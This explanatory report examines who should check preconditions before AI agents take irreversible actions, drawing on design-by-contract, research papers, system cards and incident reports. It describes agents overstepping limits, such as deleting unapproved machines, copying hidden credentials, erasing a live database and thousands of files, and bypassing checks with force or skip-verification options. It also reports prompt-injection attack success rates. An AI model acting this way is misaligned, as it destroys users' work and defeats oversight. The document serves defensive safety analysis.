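# Who should verify preconditions before irreversible actions by tool-using AI agents

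## Irreversible actions, preconditions and the parties who can check them

An AI agent is a language model that acts on outside systems through tools, together with the software that runs it. The model itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a command or use a service. The software around the model, called the harness, reads the request, passes it to the outside system and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next step. The service is the outside system that carries out the action, such as a database host or a bank.

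In an invented example, a bank customer types "close my old savings account" to an agent that has tools for listing accounts, reading balances, transferring money and closing accounts. The model calls the listing tool, which returns a current account and two savings accounts, one from 2011 and one from 2019. It takes the 2011 account to be the old one, reads its balance, finds that it is zero, and writes a call to the closing tool with that account's number. The harness sends the request to the bank under the customer's credentials, and the bank closes the account.

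The closure is right only if certain things are true when the bank carries it out:

- the number belongs to the account the customer had in mind
- the customer may close it alone (it might be a joint account)
- the balance is zero
- no salary payment or direct debit is on its way to the account.

Each of these is a precondition, a statement that must be true when an action runs for the action to be correct and permitted. Suppose the customer meant the 2019 account. Then the first precondition is false, but the run looks the same and the bank still returns a success message.

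Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, formalise the idea for coding agents. Every proposed action *a* has a set φ(*a*) of assumptions about the current state *s*, and the action is faulty if a probe of *s* finds any of them false. In 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software, they confirmed 9,595 faulty calls out of 120,801, or about 8 per cent. Most of these assumed a file, path, module or function that did not exist. The runs come from an older generation of agents, so the rate is a poor guide to current models. It also excludes mistakes that produce no error message, such as closing the wrong account, because the researchers looked for error messages to find candidates.

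### Degrees of reversibility

An irreversible action is one whose effect nobody can undo, or can undo only with great effort or expense or with another party's help. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, summarises a simpler test from automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions. Under this test, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. The test is binary, but many real cases fall in between. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes instead. The bank examples in the table are invented.

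| Class | What recovery takes | Bank example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a balance |
| R1, restorable | A saved record of the earlier state, which the agent can write back itself | Changing an account's nickname |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost | Moving money between the customer's own accounts, at the loss of a day's interest |
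| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing an account that branch staff can reopen |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Emailing a statement to a stranger |

Under the wider definition, R3 and R4 both count as irreversible. The same tool call can fall into different classes at different banks. One bank may keep closed accounts dormant for a month, while another deletes the records that night. A practitioner's blog post, tianpan.co's *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists*, argues that for tools in general, reversibility is a property of the system that receives the action. It adds that a refund or rollback is itself an action and can fail.

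Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration after an agent acts. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full; the agent, or whoever it acts for, must have the authority to write that state back without another person's intervention; and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup meets only the first requirement, so if a check after the action finds a problem, restoring from the backup may not fully undo it. For example, deleting a misdirected email from the server does not undo the disclosure if someone has already read it.

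Some actions can be reversed only if the necessary information is saved beforehand. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on several agents working in one system, gives the example of a command that drops a database and destroys the information needed to restore it. The paper therefore splits every tool into a step that saves what a reversal will need, a step that acts, and a script that reverses the action. It found no way to reverse external mail or payments.

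Restoring an earlier state can also do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, let a second writer change it afterwards, and then restored the copy the agent had started with. This erased the second writer's work in all of these tests. In a small database, dropping a table the agent had created also erased a row that someone had since added, even though the database then exactly matched its state before the agent acted. These few constructed cases, run one step at a time, show that harm can remain after the old state is restored, but not how often this happens in practice.

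An agent can also lose its record of an irreversible action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which the harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which it can roll back only in part. If the harness cuts the context back to before the account closure, the model has no trace of having closed the account, even though it remains closed. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes an interface for agents that operate ordinary applications, therefore marks the steps that a rollback will not reverse, so that users do not assume they have been undone.

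Checks after an irreversible action are still useful because finding a mistake early limits the damage, but they cannot replace a check beforehand. Relying on recovery only adds preconditions, since the backup must exist and be complete, and the agent must be allowed to restore it.

A deployer, the person or organisation that sets up the agent and gives it tools and credentials, also cannot judge how reversible a tool's actions are from its label alone. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's publisher mark it as read-only or destructive. Under the standard, deployers should not trust these hints unless they come from a trustworthy source, and the hints cannot express compensation. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints for 481 tools into their five classes, and for 118 tools the result differed from the label they had assigned themselves.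 Their labels are drafts, though, and when one of them reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI help, he matched the draft label on only 75. Careful people can disagree about how bad a tool's mistakes are, and a deployer has to decide for the particular system and account.

### The parties, and what each can see

Several parties are involved between the customer's message and the closing of the account. The deployer is seldom present when a tool call runs, so it acts in advance through the rules in the harness. The model provider, which trains and supplies the model, is even further removed from the call. Some deployers add a review model, a separate model that assesses a proposed tool call and allows or blocks it.

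| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The conversation, and whatever the tools have returned | Its own call, by not writing it or by asking first |
| Deployer's harness | Every tool call and its arguments, the log of earlier calls, the deployer's rules | Any call that passes through it |
| Review model | The proposed call and as much of the conversation as the deployer passes on | The call, provided the harness waits for the verdict and obeys it |
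| User | Their own intention, and what the screen displays | Any action for which the harness asks them first |
| Service | Its own current records, the credentials and the request | Any request that reaches it, from any agent |
| Model provider | The model's training and test results, and some of the traffic if it hosts the model | Rarely a single action; mostly it changes how the model behaves across all deployments |

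The first four rows correspond to four kinds of check. In a self-check, the acting model checks its own action before it calls the tool. A code gate is a deterministic rule in the harness that refuses a tool call unless a recorded condition holds. The review model gives a judgement, and a confirmation prompt lets the user approve or reject the action before it runs. Each check can fail in two ways. Its miss rate is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. A gate that refuses every closure has a miss rate of zero but is useless because it also stops every acceptable closure.

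No party in the table can see all four preconditions for closing the account. Only the customer knows which account she meant. The bank knows who holds the account and what is about to arrive in it, but the model has this information only if a tool reports it. Both can see the balance, but the model's figure is a minute older than the bank's, which is one reason for the view that the party carrying out the action should make the last check. Whether a party that can see a fact has a legal duty to check it is a separate question.

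### Design by contract and defensive programming

Programmers argued about who should check preconditions long before there were AI agents. In an ordinary program, one piece of code, the caller or client, calls another, a routine, which works only under certain conditions. Bertrand Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, made the caller responsible for meeting the conditions that the routine's declaration lists as its precondition. If a call breaks the precondition, the routine doesn't have to produce a correct result. Meyer did not want both sides to check the same condition, so each condition goes either into the declared precondition or into a test inside the routine, "but never in both".

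His main argument was that redundant tests add complexity. They add code, which creates more places for errors, and those places seem to call for more tests. He also pointed out that guaranteeing a condition takes less work than testing it. A caller that has just put an element into a queue can remove one without checking whether the queue is empty. The caller also often has more information. In *Design by Contract*, the longer chapter from which he adapted the article, he asks how a general-purpose queue could determine what to do when a caller tries to remove an element and there is none. Only the caller has the information needed to interpret an empty queue in the context of its task.

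In defensive programming, by contrast, the routine tests everything, even what the caller may have tested already. Meyer reports the usual defence, that a needless check at least does no harm, and he is right that it is weak. There are better defences. Norvell (2009), in the lecture slides *Specification of methods*, compares such checks to fuses in a power circuit, which make a faulty system fail before it does more damage. Huisman, in *Design by Contract*, a lecture on Meyer's method, asks whether the routine can trust its caller at all. On a network, the caller is usually someone else's machine. RFC 1122, a 1989 standard for computers on the internet, reprinted in *Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia*, therefore tells programmers to prepare for "every conceivable error, no matter how unlikely". The same passage also advises them to be liberal in what they accept, but that advice suits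 data packets much better than irreversible actions such as closing an account.

Eiffel, the programming language built on Meyer's theory, still tests preconditions. By default, it evaluates a routine's precondition on each call and raises an exception if the condition is false. The programmer writes the condition once, and the test appears neither in the caller's code nor in the body of the routine. Meyer chose this default because a published library has normally earned some confidence, while the program that calls it may be new and full of mistakes.

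For Meyer, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller, and once somebody corrects it, the call is right from then on. The Eiffel tutorial (2001) therefore says that programmers may switch the tests off, because a correct program never trips them. A model that is right only most of the time cannot be corrected this way. If it picks the right account 99 times in 100, it closes the wrong one 100 times in every 10,000, and there is no line of code to fix. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but it still could not guarantee that every call is right.

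*Defensive Checking Versus Input Validation* (Khlebnikov and Lakos, 2020), a paper for the committee that maintains the C++ language, distinguishes two kinds of check. Defensive checks look for a program's own defects, and its owner can remove them once confident that the defects are gone. Input validation tests data that enters from outside the trusted part of the system, and it is never safe to remove. The paper gives two ways to tell them apart. Developers control their own code but not the input, and defects become rarer over time while bad input keeps arriving at much the same rate.

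A tool call is much closer to outside input than to internal code, so the checks on it are permanent. The call is arguably internal because the deployer chose the model, wrote its instructions and runs the harness. But the deployer cannot repair the model as a programmer repairs a function, and the model's output depends on customers' phrasing, web pages and emails that the deployer has never seen. The Eiffel tutorial limits contracts to relations between two software modules, which excludes humans and external devices. Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* (2004), in a passage quoted by De Programmatica Ipsum, gives the rule of thumb that assertions are for conditions that should never occur and error-handling code is for conditions the programmer expects. A deployer should expect wrong tool calls, so under this rule they need error-handling code.

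The contract also relies on two assumptions that can fail in this setting. The first is that the caller can check what it must guarantee. The Eiffel tutorial treats this as a matter of good faith, since a routine must not demand something that an honest caller cannot check. A bank that makes "no pending direct debit" a precondition, but offers no tool that reports pending debits, requires the model to guarantee something it cannot check. The second assumption is that nothing changes between the test and the call. Meyer conceded that this fails when several processes run at once. For example, a caller may find space in a queue, but another caller fills it before the first call arrives. The first caller's check is then stale, meaning that it was right when made but no longer holds when the action runs. Similarly, an agent that reads a zero balance and then spends a minute on other steps leaves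 time for a salary payment to arrive before it acts.

When the bank closes the account, it can check the balance, the authority and the pending debits, but it cannot check whether the customer meant the 2011 account, because it never saw the conversation. That precondition has to be checked on the caller's side, where the model may be wrong about it. Meyer's demand that each condition be explicitly assigned to a party therefore still holds. His ban on checking twice is harder to defend. He was objecting to blind repetition, such as two checks that read the same old balance, but a customer who sees "Savings, opened 2011" on a confirmation prompt and answers no is using knowledge that neither the model nor the bank had.

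## Listing what must be true before the action

Before a deployer can assign a precondition to anyone, somebody has to write it down as a statement that is either true or false. "No process is running on this server" qualifies because one command can check it, whereas two engineers could look at the same server and disagree about whether it is "safe to delete."

Tool descriptions seldom state preconditions. The model receives a schema for each tool, which formally describes the tool's name and arguments. Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, point out that a schema covers how to call a tool but not when. To fill this gap, they borrow from STRIPS, an early planning system that described every action by its preconditions and effects. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that checks preconditions against a record of typed entries, which it keeps separate from the free text of the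 conversation.

Some checks cannot establish whether a condition is true or false, so *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) allows a third result, unknown. Its checks run after an action, when a database may not yet show the change, but checks run before an action can also be inconclusive. The detector that Shan and colleagues built for coding agents lets a call through when its result is inconclusive. This is reasonable there because recovering from a faulty call took a median of only three extra steps, but before an irreversible action, an unknown result should count as false.

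### Five kinds of precondition

| Precondition | Who holds the evidence | Can code decide it? | What happens if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call is well formed | The harness, which has the schema | Yes | Usually an error message; sometimes the tool misreads an argument and acts on it |
| The target exists and is the one meant | The service knows what exists; the user knows which one they meant | Existence, yes; identity, only if the user gave an exact name or picked from a list | The right action hits the wrong account, file or machine |
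| The state is safe | The service, and whoever stores the backup | Mostly, if a tool reports the state | The action destroys unsaved work or stops a running job |
| The required earlier steps are done | The harness's log | Yes, if each step leaves a record | The action runs before, say, an identity check |
| The user authorised this effect on this target | The user, and the record of what they wrote | Only against an explicit list or approval | The model's guess about the user's wishes serves as permission |

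**Form.** Of the faulty calls that Shan and colleagues confirmed, about 13 per cent broke a tool's schema. In one example, an agent tried to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file by passing those two numbers to a search tool, which takes a file name in that position. No file was called "100", so the call failed harmlessly. A well-formed call can still be badly wrong. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, Ticong (2026) relays a developer's account that a subagent, a second agent started for part of the job, received an incorrect or incomplete path and began deleting files from his home directory. An incomplete path is often a valid path to somewhere else, so a schema check would accept it.

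The target must be the one the user meant, which is harder to check than whether it exists. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" or moving "the launch" meeting, many of which had several plausible candidates. The models never chose the wrong tool, but when they had to act without asking, they picked the wrong person, document or event in 24 to 26 per cent of runs. Filtering the tools or retrieving the candidates first barely helped. The tasks were few and designed to be confusing, so the error rate does not carry over to ordinary office work, but the results do show that an agent can score perfectly on tool choice and still act on the wrong target.

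Some services already check the **state** of what an action will affect. Git, the program most developers use to store versions of their code, lets them keep several working copies of a project, called worktrees. Mergify's *the day my ai agent deleted 29 git worktrees* explains that Git won't remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes unless the command includes `--force`. Where a service has no such check, the deployer has to find a tool that reports the state, and its report may be out of date by the time the action runs.

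Preconditions about earlier steps suit code well because the harness can check them against its own log. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tests a rule that no tool may change a record until the log shows a successful identity verification. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) gives similar examples as short Python functions, which check that the agent has logged in with the right permissions, that an earlier search has returned something, or that the plan has reached the stage "confirmed". The last check needs care because a log entry can prove that the user confirmed a plan, but that plan may not have included the deletion the agent now proposes.

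### The case of the three virtual machines

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the safety testing of that model family, describes a case from the company's internal use. A user authorised an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, to delete remote virtual machines 1, 2 and 3 (simulated computers that run on a server). The agent could not find those names in one namespace, a part of a system with its own set of names. Without asking, it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7, killed active processes on them and force-removed worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be gone, and stopped after the user objected.

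OpenAI published only a short summary by its internal traffic monitor. The summary includes no report that the agent went on to delete the three machines themselves, so the known damage is limited to the processes and the worktrees.

| Precondition for a destructive command on machine 5, 6 or 7 | Was it true? |
|---|---|
| The command is well formed | Yes, since it ran |
| The machine exists | Yes |
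| It is one of the machines the user meant | No |
| No process is active on it | No |
| It holds no uncommitted work | Unknown; probably false for machine 6 |
| The agent has reported that it could not find the approved names | No, it substituted others without asking |
| The user authorised destructive commands on this machine | No |

Checking the target machine against the user's approved list would have prevented all of this. Let *A* be the set of machines the user approved, here {1, 2, 3}. The harness runs a destructive command on machine *m* only if *m* is in *A*. Machine 5 is not in *A*, so the harness refuses the command before it kills any process. The harness doesn't have to judge whether machine 5 looks like a sensible replacement. Because the user gave exact names, the same check confirms both the machine's identity and the user's authorisation.

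For the test to work, the harness must save the list when the user approves it, and the model must not be able to edit it afterwards. Each entry should also include the namespace. Otherwise, the agent might find another team's "machine 1" in a different namespace, and the comparison would pass.

The list would not have protected everything, though. If the agent had found machine 1 while a colleague was running a job on it, the target would have been on the list, but the action would still have killed the job. Conditions about the target's state therefore need their own checks. For example, Git refuses to remove a worktree with uncommitted changes unless forced.

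A failed search in one namespace also doesn't establish whether the machines exist, because they might have been in another namespace or already deleted. The condition "machine 1 exists" was unknown, and the agent should have stopped and reported that. OpenAI attributes this type of behaviour in coding work partly to the model reading its instructions as allowing anything they don't clearly prohibit. It describes such cases as rare, though more frequent than with GPT-5.5. A list of approved targets reverses this default by forbidding any target not on it.

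### Why authorisation is the hardest kind

The user in that case had named the machines, but most people are less precise. A developer who types "clean up my branches" hasn't said which branches are finished or whether cleaning up means deleting. A branch is a separate line of work in git, often stored both on the developer's computer and on a server the team shares. Deleting the local copy mostly affects the developer, but deleting the remote copy removes it for the whole team.

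Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about its coding agent's permission system, describes a real case of this. A user asked the agent to delete old branches, and it listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match their names and issued the deletion. Even if the command was well formed and the branches all existed and contained nothing unsaved, the deletion could still be wrong, because git has no record of whether the user meant the remote branches. Claude Code's default rules, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, accordingly list deleting remote branches as a destructive action in its own right.

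Approval must also cover the action's effect. "Clean up the PR" identifies the target, a pull request (a set of changes that a developer proposes to colleagues), but it does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tested its review model on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and the model let 17 per cent through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated a remark like "Clean up the PR" as consent. There were only about nine misses, but they suggest that recognising a deletion is easier than working out whether somebody agreed to it.

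A user who gives an agent a goal hasn't authorised every means of reaching it, either. In another case from the system card, a user asked the agent to keep a data pipeline running. When a job could not read its files, the agent searched hidden credential stores, copied access tokens to another machine and restarted the job. The user had never agreed to this use of credentials.

The service also cannot rely on credentials to confirm that the preconditions hold. When another Anthropic user wrote "cancel my job", the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else. If the user's account has permission to cancel other people's jobs, the service will accept the request, because permission to use a tool is much broader than consent to one action.

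Users also leave a lot unsaid because a colleague would understand it. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, looked disposable but held the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted it. The researchers then ran Claude Code on matched pairs of tasks, with and without a written statement of what the user had authorised. It overstepped in 17.1 per cent of runs without the statement and in none with it. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with 20 combinations of agent and model, found unauthorised extra actions in 19.51 per cent of harmless tasks. Both studies used tasks designed to tempt the agent, so everyday rates are probably lower.

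A written statement of scope lets the agent match text instead of inferring the limits. That made it a nuisance for Qu and colleagues, but it gives a deployer good reason to ask for one. Code can also compare the target with it. Where the user has given no scope, Anthropic instructs its review model to treat everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This is the right default for irreversible actions, though it means more interruptions.

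### How such lists go wrong

A list of preconditions can omit the one that matters. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) relays a developer's account of asking Claude Code to rebuild a test folder. The agent emptied the correct folder, but 614 of the directories inside it were links to his live files. The deletion followed the links and destroyed 48,218 of those files in 103 seconds. A check that the target was the test folder would have passed. The missing condition was that the folder contained no links to anything outside it. Code can test this, but few people would think of it in advance.

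Automated lists have the same weakness. The detector built by Shan and colleagues missed 390 of 1,401 faulty calls. About three quarters of these misses occurred before it tested anything, mostly because it had not extracted the relevant condition from the command. Suresh Babu and Iyer argue that writing lists by hand is expensive and error-prone, and that the lists fall out of date as tools change, so they had a model infer the lists from documentation and recorded runs. On 102 simulated tasks, agents using the inferred lists succeeded 98 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for agents using the reference lists. But the recorded runs were mainly successful ones, which show what a tool changes but little about what makes it fail. Most of the inferred conditions also take the form "the agent has an event identifier", which is true even if the identifier belongs to the wrong event.

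Other conditions are too vague to test. "A backup exists" was arguably true for the developer with the test folder, who had a git repository, but the same deletion damaged the repository's stored history. Qu and colleagues mention a company, PocketOS, that kept its production database and backup on the same storage volume, and an agent erased both. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor recovered his lecture notes from Dropbox, an online storage service. A testable version of the condition would be "a copy made since the last change exists in storage that this agent's credentials cannot delete". "This is the test database" is also too vague. One of the developers in Ticong's article reported that the agent had run destructive tests on a live database and cleared its tables. The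 harness could check this condition by comparing the database's address with a list of production addresses.

Adding conditions also does harm eventually. If an action has 20 conditions and each wrongly fails 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the list stops about 18 per cent of acceptable actions (1 − 0.99²⁰). A single strict condition can be worse. Suresh Babu and Indukuri also tested a gate that let the agent act only if the best candidate was a strong match and clearly ahead of the next one. It eliminated wrong targets, but the share of completed tasks fell from 74 to 32 per cent. Judging by their figures, in about 60 per cent of all runs the gate held the agent back although the task had a recoverable answer. They report no unnecessary questions, but they count a question as unnecessary only if the task had a single plausible target.

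People who are refused that often look for workarounds, and so do agents. In one of Anthropic's cases, a check before a software release failed, and the agent retried with an option that skips verification. Mergify's agent needed `--force` to remove one worktree whose directory was already gone. After the user answered "yeah go ahead" to a vague cleanup proposal, the agent kept the option in a loop over all the other worktrees. Deployers can make such workarounds less likely by requiring the full list only for actions they cannot easily reverse. For example, Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside the project without review because developers can inspect those changes through version control.

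## Letting the model check for itself

Once a deployer has a list of preconditions, the simplest option is to give the list to the acting model and ask it to check them. This requires no new software and covers tools that the deployer adds later. But if the model skips the check or gets it wrong, the harness still runs the call.

### How to make a model check

A model provider can train the model to check before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a common accident in which an agent, cleaning up after a long job, undoes the user's changes in the same folder along with its own. To prevent this, OpenAI put simulated user work into the training tasks and trained the model to revert only its own changes.

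A provider or deployer can also put instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation starts. OpenAI trains its models to follow two confirmation policies supplied this way, its own for high-risk actions and one that the developer can adapt. OpenAI can then change its own policy quickly if it finds a problem.

A deployer can go further and write a procedure, such as "read the balance, list the pending payments, then close the account". The shortest useful procedure is to read the current state before changing it. Unlike with a code gate, the model itself decides whether it has completed each step.

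Claude Code's system prompt combines several of these ideas under the heading "Executing actions with care", according to *System Prompt*, a third-party copy of the text from version 2.1.32. The model may freely take local, reversible actions such as editing files or running tests. By default, it must ask the user before taking actions that are hard to reverse or affect shared systems, including dropping database tables, killing processes and sending messages. One approval does not carry over to other contexts unless the user has put it in a standing instruction file. The model should investigate unfamiliar files or branches before deleting them, because they may be the user's unfinished work. If a lock file, which marks something as in use, blocks the model, it should find out which process holds the lock.

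The instruction has two weak points. A user who asks the agent to work more autonomously turns off the default of asking first, although the model should still consider the risks. The instruction also applies only if the model recognises that an action is risky, and a command's name is a poor guide to risk.

### The case for self-checks

The model has read the request and often the files, so it can notice conditions that nobody put on a list. Suppose the customer's 2011 savings account has the nickname "Tax money, do not close". No bank would write a rule for that, but a model that reads the account details can stop and ask about it.

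The model can also look up what it doesn't know. If it cannot tell whether a server is in use, it can list the running processes and find out who started them. If nobody has recorded this information, a code gate can only refuse the call. If an action is blocked, the model can look for a safer one, such as renaming a folder instead of deleting it.

For these reasons, self-checks suit the many uncommon, small actions that nobody will write a rule for. They also improve the other checks, because a model that has read the current state can show the user exactly what it is about to delete.

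### Why a self-check is not a guarantee

A model's output varies from run to run, so in the same situation it may check first in one run and delete without checking in the next. Anthropic describes a test of this in the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Staff collected internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. They cut each session off just before that action, had Mythos Preview and the older Claude Opus 4.6 each write one next action, and had another model judge it. Both models took a destructive action less than half the time, although the original model had done so every time. Mythos Preview acted destructively less often than Opus 4.6, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions staff used.

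Anthropic chose sessions in which something had already gone wrong, so these figures are not everyday accident rates. They may also make the models look better than they are, because only one action is judged, and a model that looks at the folder again and then deletes it would pass.

A more serious problem is that the model checks its action with the same beliefs that led to it. The share of all actions that are aimed at the wrong target and still go ahead is the share with the wrong target multiplied by the check's miss rate on those actions. Suppose a model picks the wrong account in 100 of every 10,000 closures. A check that uses independent evidence and misses 5 per cent of these errors lets 5 wrong closures through. If the model checks its own choice and misses 80 per cent because it still treats the choice as right, 80 go through. These numbers are invented, but they show why a deployer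 needs to know the miss rate for cases where the model is already mistaken, since its accuracy on questions in general can be much better.

Asking the model whether it is sure gives it no new evidence. Having it read the system's state helps more, provided the result could show that the model is wrong. For example, checking an account's opening date can reveal that the model has the wrong account, but rereading a zero balance cannot.

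Even a model that correctly judges an action to be harmful may still take it. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, a later model, still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model is aware these actions are transgressive while it takes them. More information about the danger would not help much in such cases.

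Reading more also exposes the model to text from strangers, which may contain hidden instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes a test, built with the security company Gray Swan and others, of 1,130 such attacks meant to cause irreversible harm, such as destroying data or making unintended payments. A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 per cent of cases. An attacker can usually try again, and the chance of success within 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 per cent. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but some attacks succeeded even against its own model.

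### What the providers' tests measure

OpenAI reports GPT-5.5's scores on two tests. The first measures whether the model avoids accidental destructive actions. The second, which is harder, measures whether it can undo its own changes after a long job without losing the user's changes. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

| Model | Destructive actions avoided | Own changes perfectly undone | User's work kept |
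|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

OpenAI doesn't give the number of test cases or the scoring rules. If 0.90 is the share of runs without a destructive action, GPT-5.5 took a destructive action in one run out of ten, but how often it would do so in ordinary work depends on how hard the test cases are. A model's score on one kind of task may also be a poor guide to its performance on another. GPT-5.3-Codex was second best at avoiding destructive actions but worst at preserving the user's work. For an agent that tidies shared folders, the last column is therefore more relevant, and there GPT-5.5 is only slightly ahead of its predecessor.

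OpenAI also tests whether GPT-5.5 asks for confirmation when it operates a computer. The model scored 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes communication and 0.94 for a general category. These scores are high, but the model has to notice that an action needs confirmation before it can ask, which is easier with a payment than with a command that looks harmless.

Anthropic tests for a different failing, in which an overeager agent exceeds its permissions in order to finish a job. In its simulated production test, the model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects, under time pressure and with no human to ask. A run fails as "destructive" if the model disrupts other users or services, and as "ineffective" if it gives up without looking properly for a safe solution. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3 per cent of runs and ineffective in another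 0.5 per cent. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the card, puts the combined failure rate at 8.2 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 25.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

This is the best published evidence for self-checks, because the model became safer without simply refusing more. The strict gate that Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested prevented actions on wrong targets, but it also stopped most of the tasks. In Anthropic's test, another model writes the tool results in place of real servers, so the test may miss the oddities of real systems, such as a comparison command that also erases a database. The test also measures whether the model oversteps when the scenario encourages it to. A model can mistake a live database for a test one without any such encouragement, so it could pass this test and still erase the live database.

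In a third exercise, an automated audit of about 2,300 simulated investigations per model, Anthropic compared scores for reckless tool use with scores for deception. It found no case in which the final Mythos Preview concealed a destructive action. Not concealing such an action helps a user limit the damage afterwards, but it doesn't prevent the damage.

Later models have improved unevenly. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Anthropic found Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking for permission. Anthropic reports substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.7. Reckless behaviour fell again with Opus 5, but Anthropic found that it ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5 and about as often as Opus 4.8. Ignored constraints matter to a deployer whose safeguard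 is an instruction in the system prompt.

A model can make fewer mistakes per task and cause more accidents in total. Mythos Preview had a lower rate of reckless tool use than earlier models, but Anthropic saw more incidents with it and attributed the increase mostly to the wider range of work people gave it.

Deployers can't get *m* from any of these scores, which record whether something bad happened. An agent that deletes the right folder without checking can score as well as one that checks first. To estimate *m*, a tester could mislead the model, for example by labelling a copy of the live database "test", and count how often it discovers the mistake before acting.

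### The database and the 48,000 files

Four days after the date of the Opus 5 card, the model erased a live database, according to its user. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists the case under 28 July and attributes the account to the developer, who had given the agent access to the production system of a personal project. According to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), a Russian news article based on the developer's Reddit post, the developer connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own.

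The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds like a harmless comparison. For this comparison, Prisma can use a shadow database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds from saved instructions. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database, and Prisma emptied all 22 tables. The losses included nearly 130 records of tools, along with users and reviews. Two tables disappeared entirely because the saved instructions were too old to include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

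According to Antipov's headline, the model confused the production database with a test one. That may be right, but the reported facts also fit another explanation. The model may have recognised the address as the live one but not known, or not considered, that Prisma empties whatever database it receives in that position. In that case, checking whether the database was production would not have helped, since the model could have correctly concluded that it was and still run what it took for a comparison. It needed to check what the option does. The Claude Code instruction lists dropping tables as an action that needs confirmation, but the model must first realise that the command drops them. If the July version still had the same wording, the developer's permission to work independently would also have relaxed the duty to ask.

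In the September case, Claude Code deleted 48,218 live files while clearing a test folder. This case is different because the agent apparently did take a precaution. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the developer had ordered 11 repairs to software for analysing stock-options data and that the agent was to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went smoothly. For the last, the agent had to replace the old test copy, which was linked to the live files by junctions, Windows folders that point to another location.

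According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent wrote its own deletion script in Python and included a guard against following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer. Junctions are not symbolic links, so the guard did not stop the script from entering them. The script removed 55,550 files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the test copy. Neither the damaged git repository nor Claude Code's undo function could restore the rest. The undo function covers edits made with the agent's own file tools but not deletions by shell command, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*.

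If this account is right, the model had thought of the general danger but was wrong about one detail of Windows. If it had checked the guard again with the same belief, it would probably have reached the same answer. A better check would have compared the number of files the script was about to delete (55,550) with a record of how many the test copy should contain (7,332). Noticing that difference doesn't require knowing about junctions.

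Both stories rest on what the users wrote. In the September case, the developer published logs, which are the source of the 103-second figure, but has since taken down the Reddit post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* therefore calls the deletion alleged. The reports are useful examples of how a self-check can fail, but they don't measure how often it does.

### What a confession is worth

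Both agents admitted the damage. The first wrote, in Antipov's Russian version, that the database was destroyed and that the agent itself was to blame. The second addressed the developer by name and asked him to stop and read. According to Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*, the agent in the PocketOS case also explained that it had acted on its own when it should have asked first.

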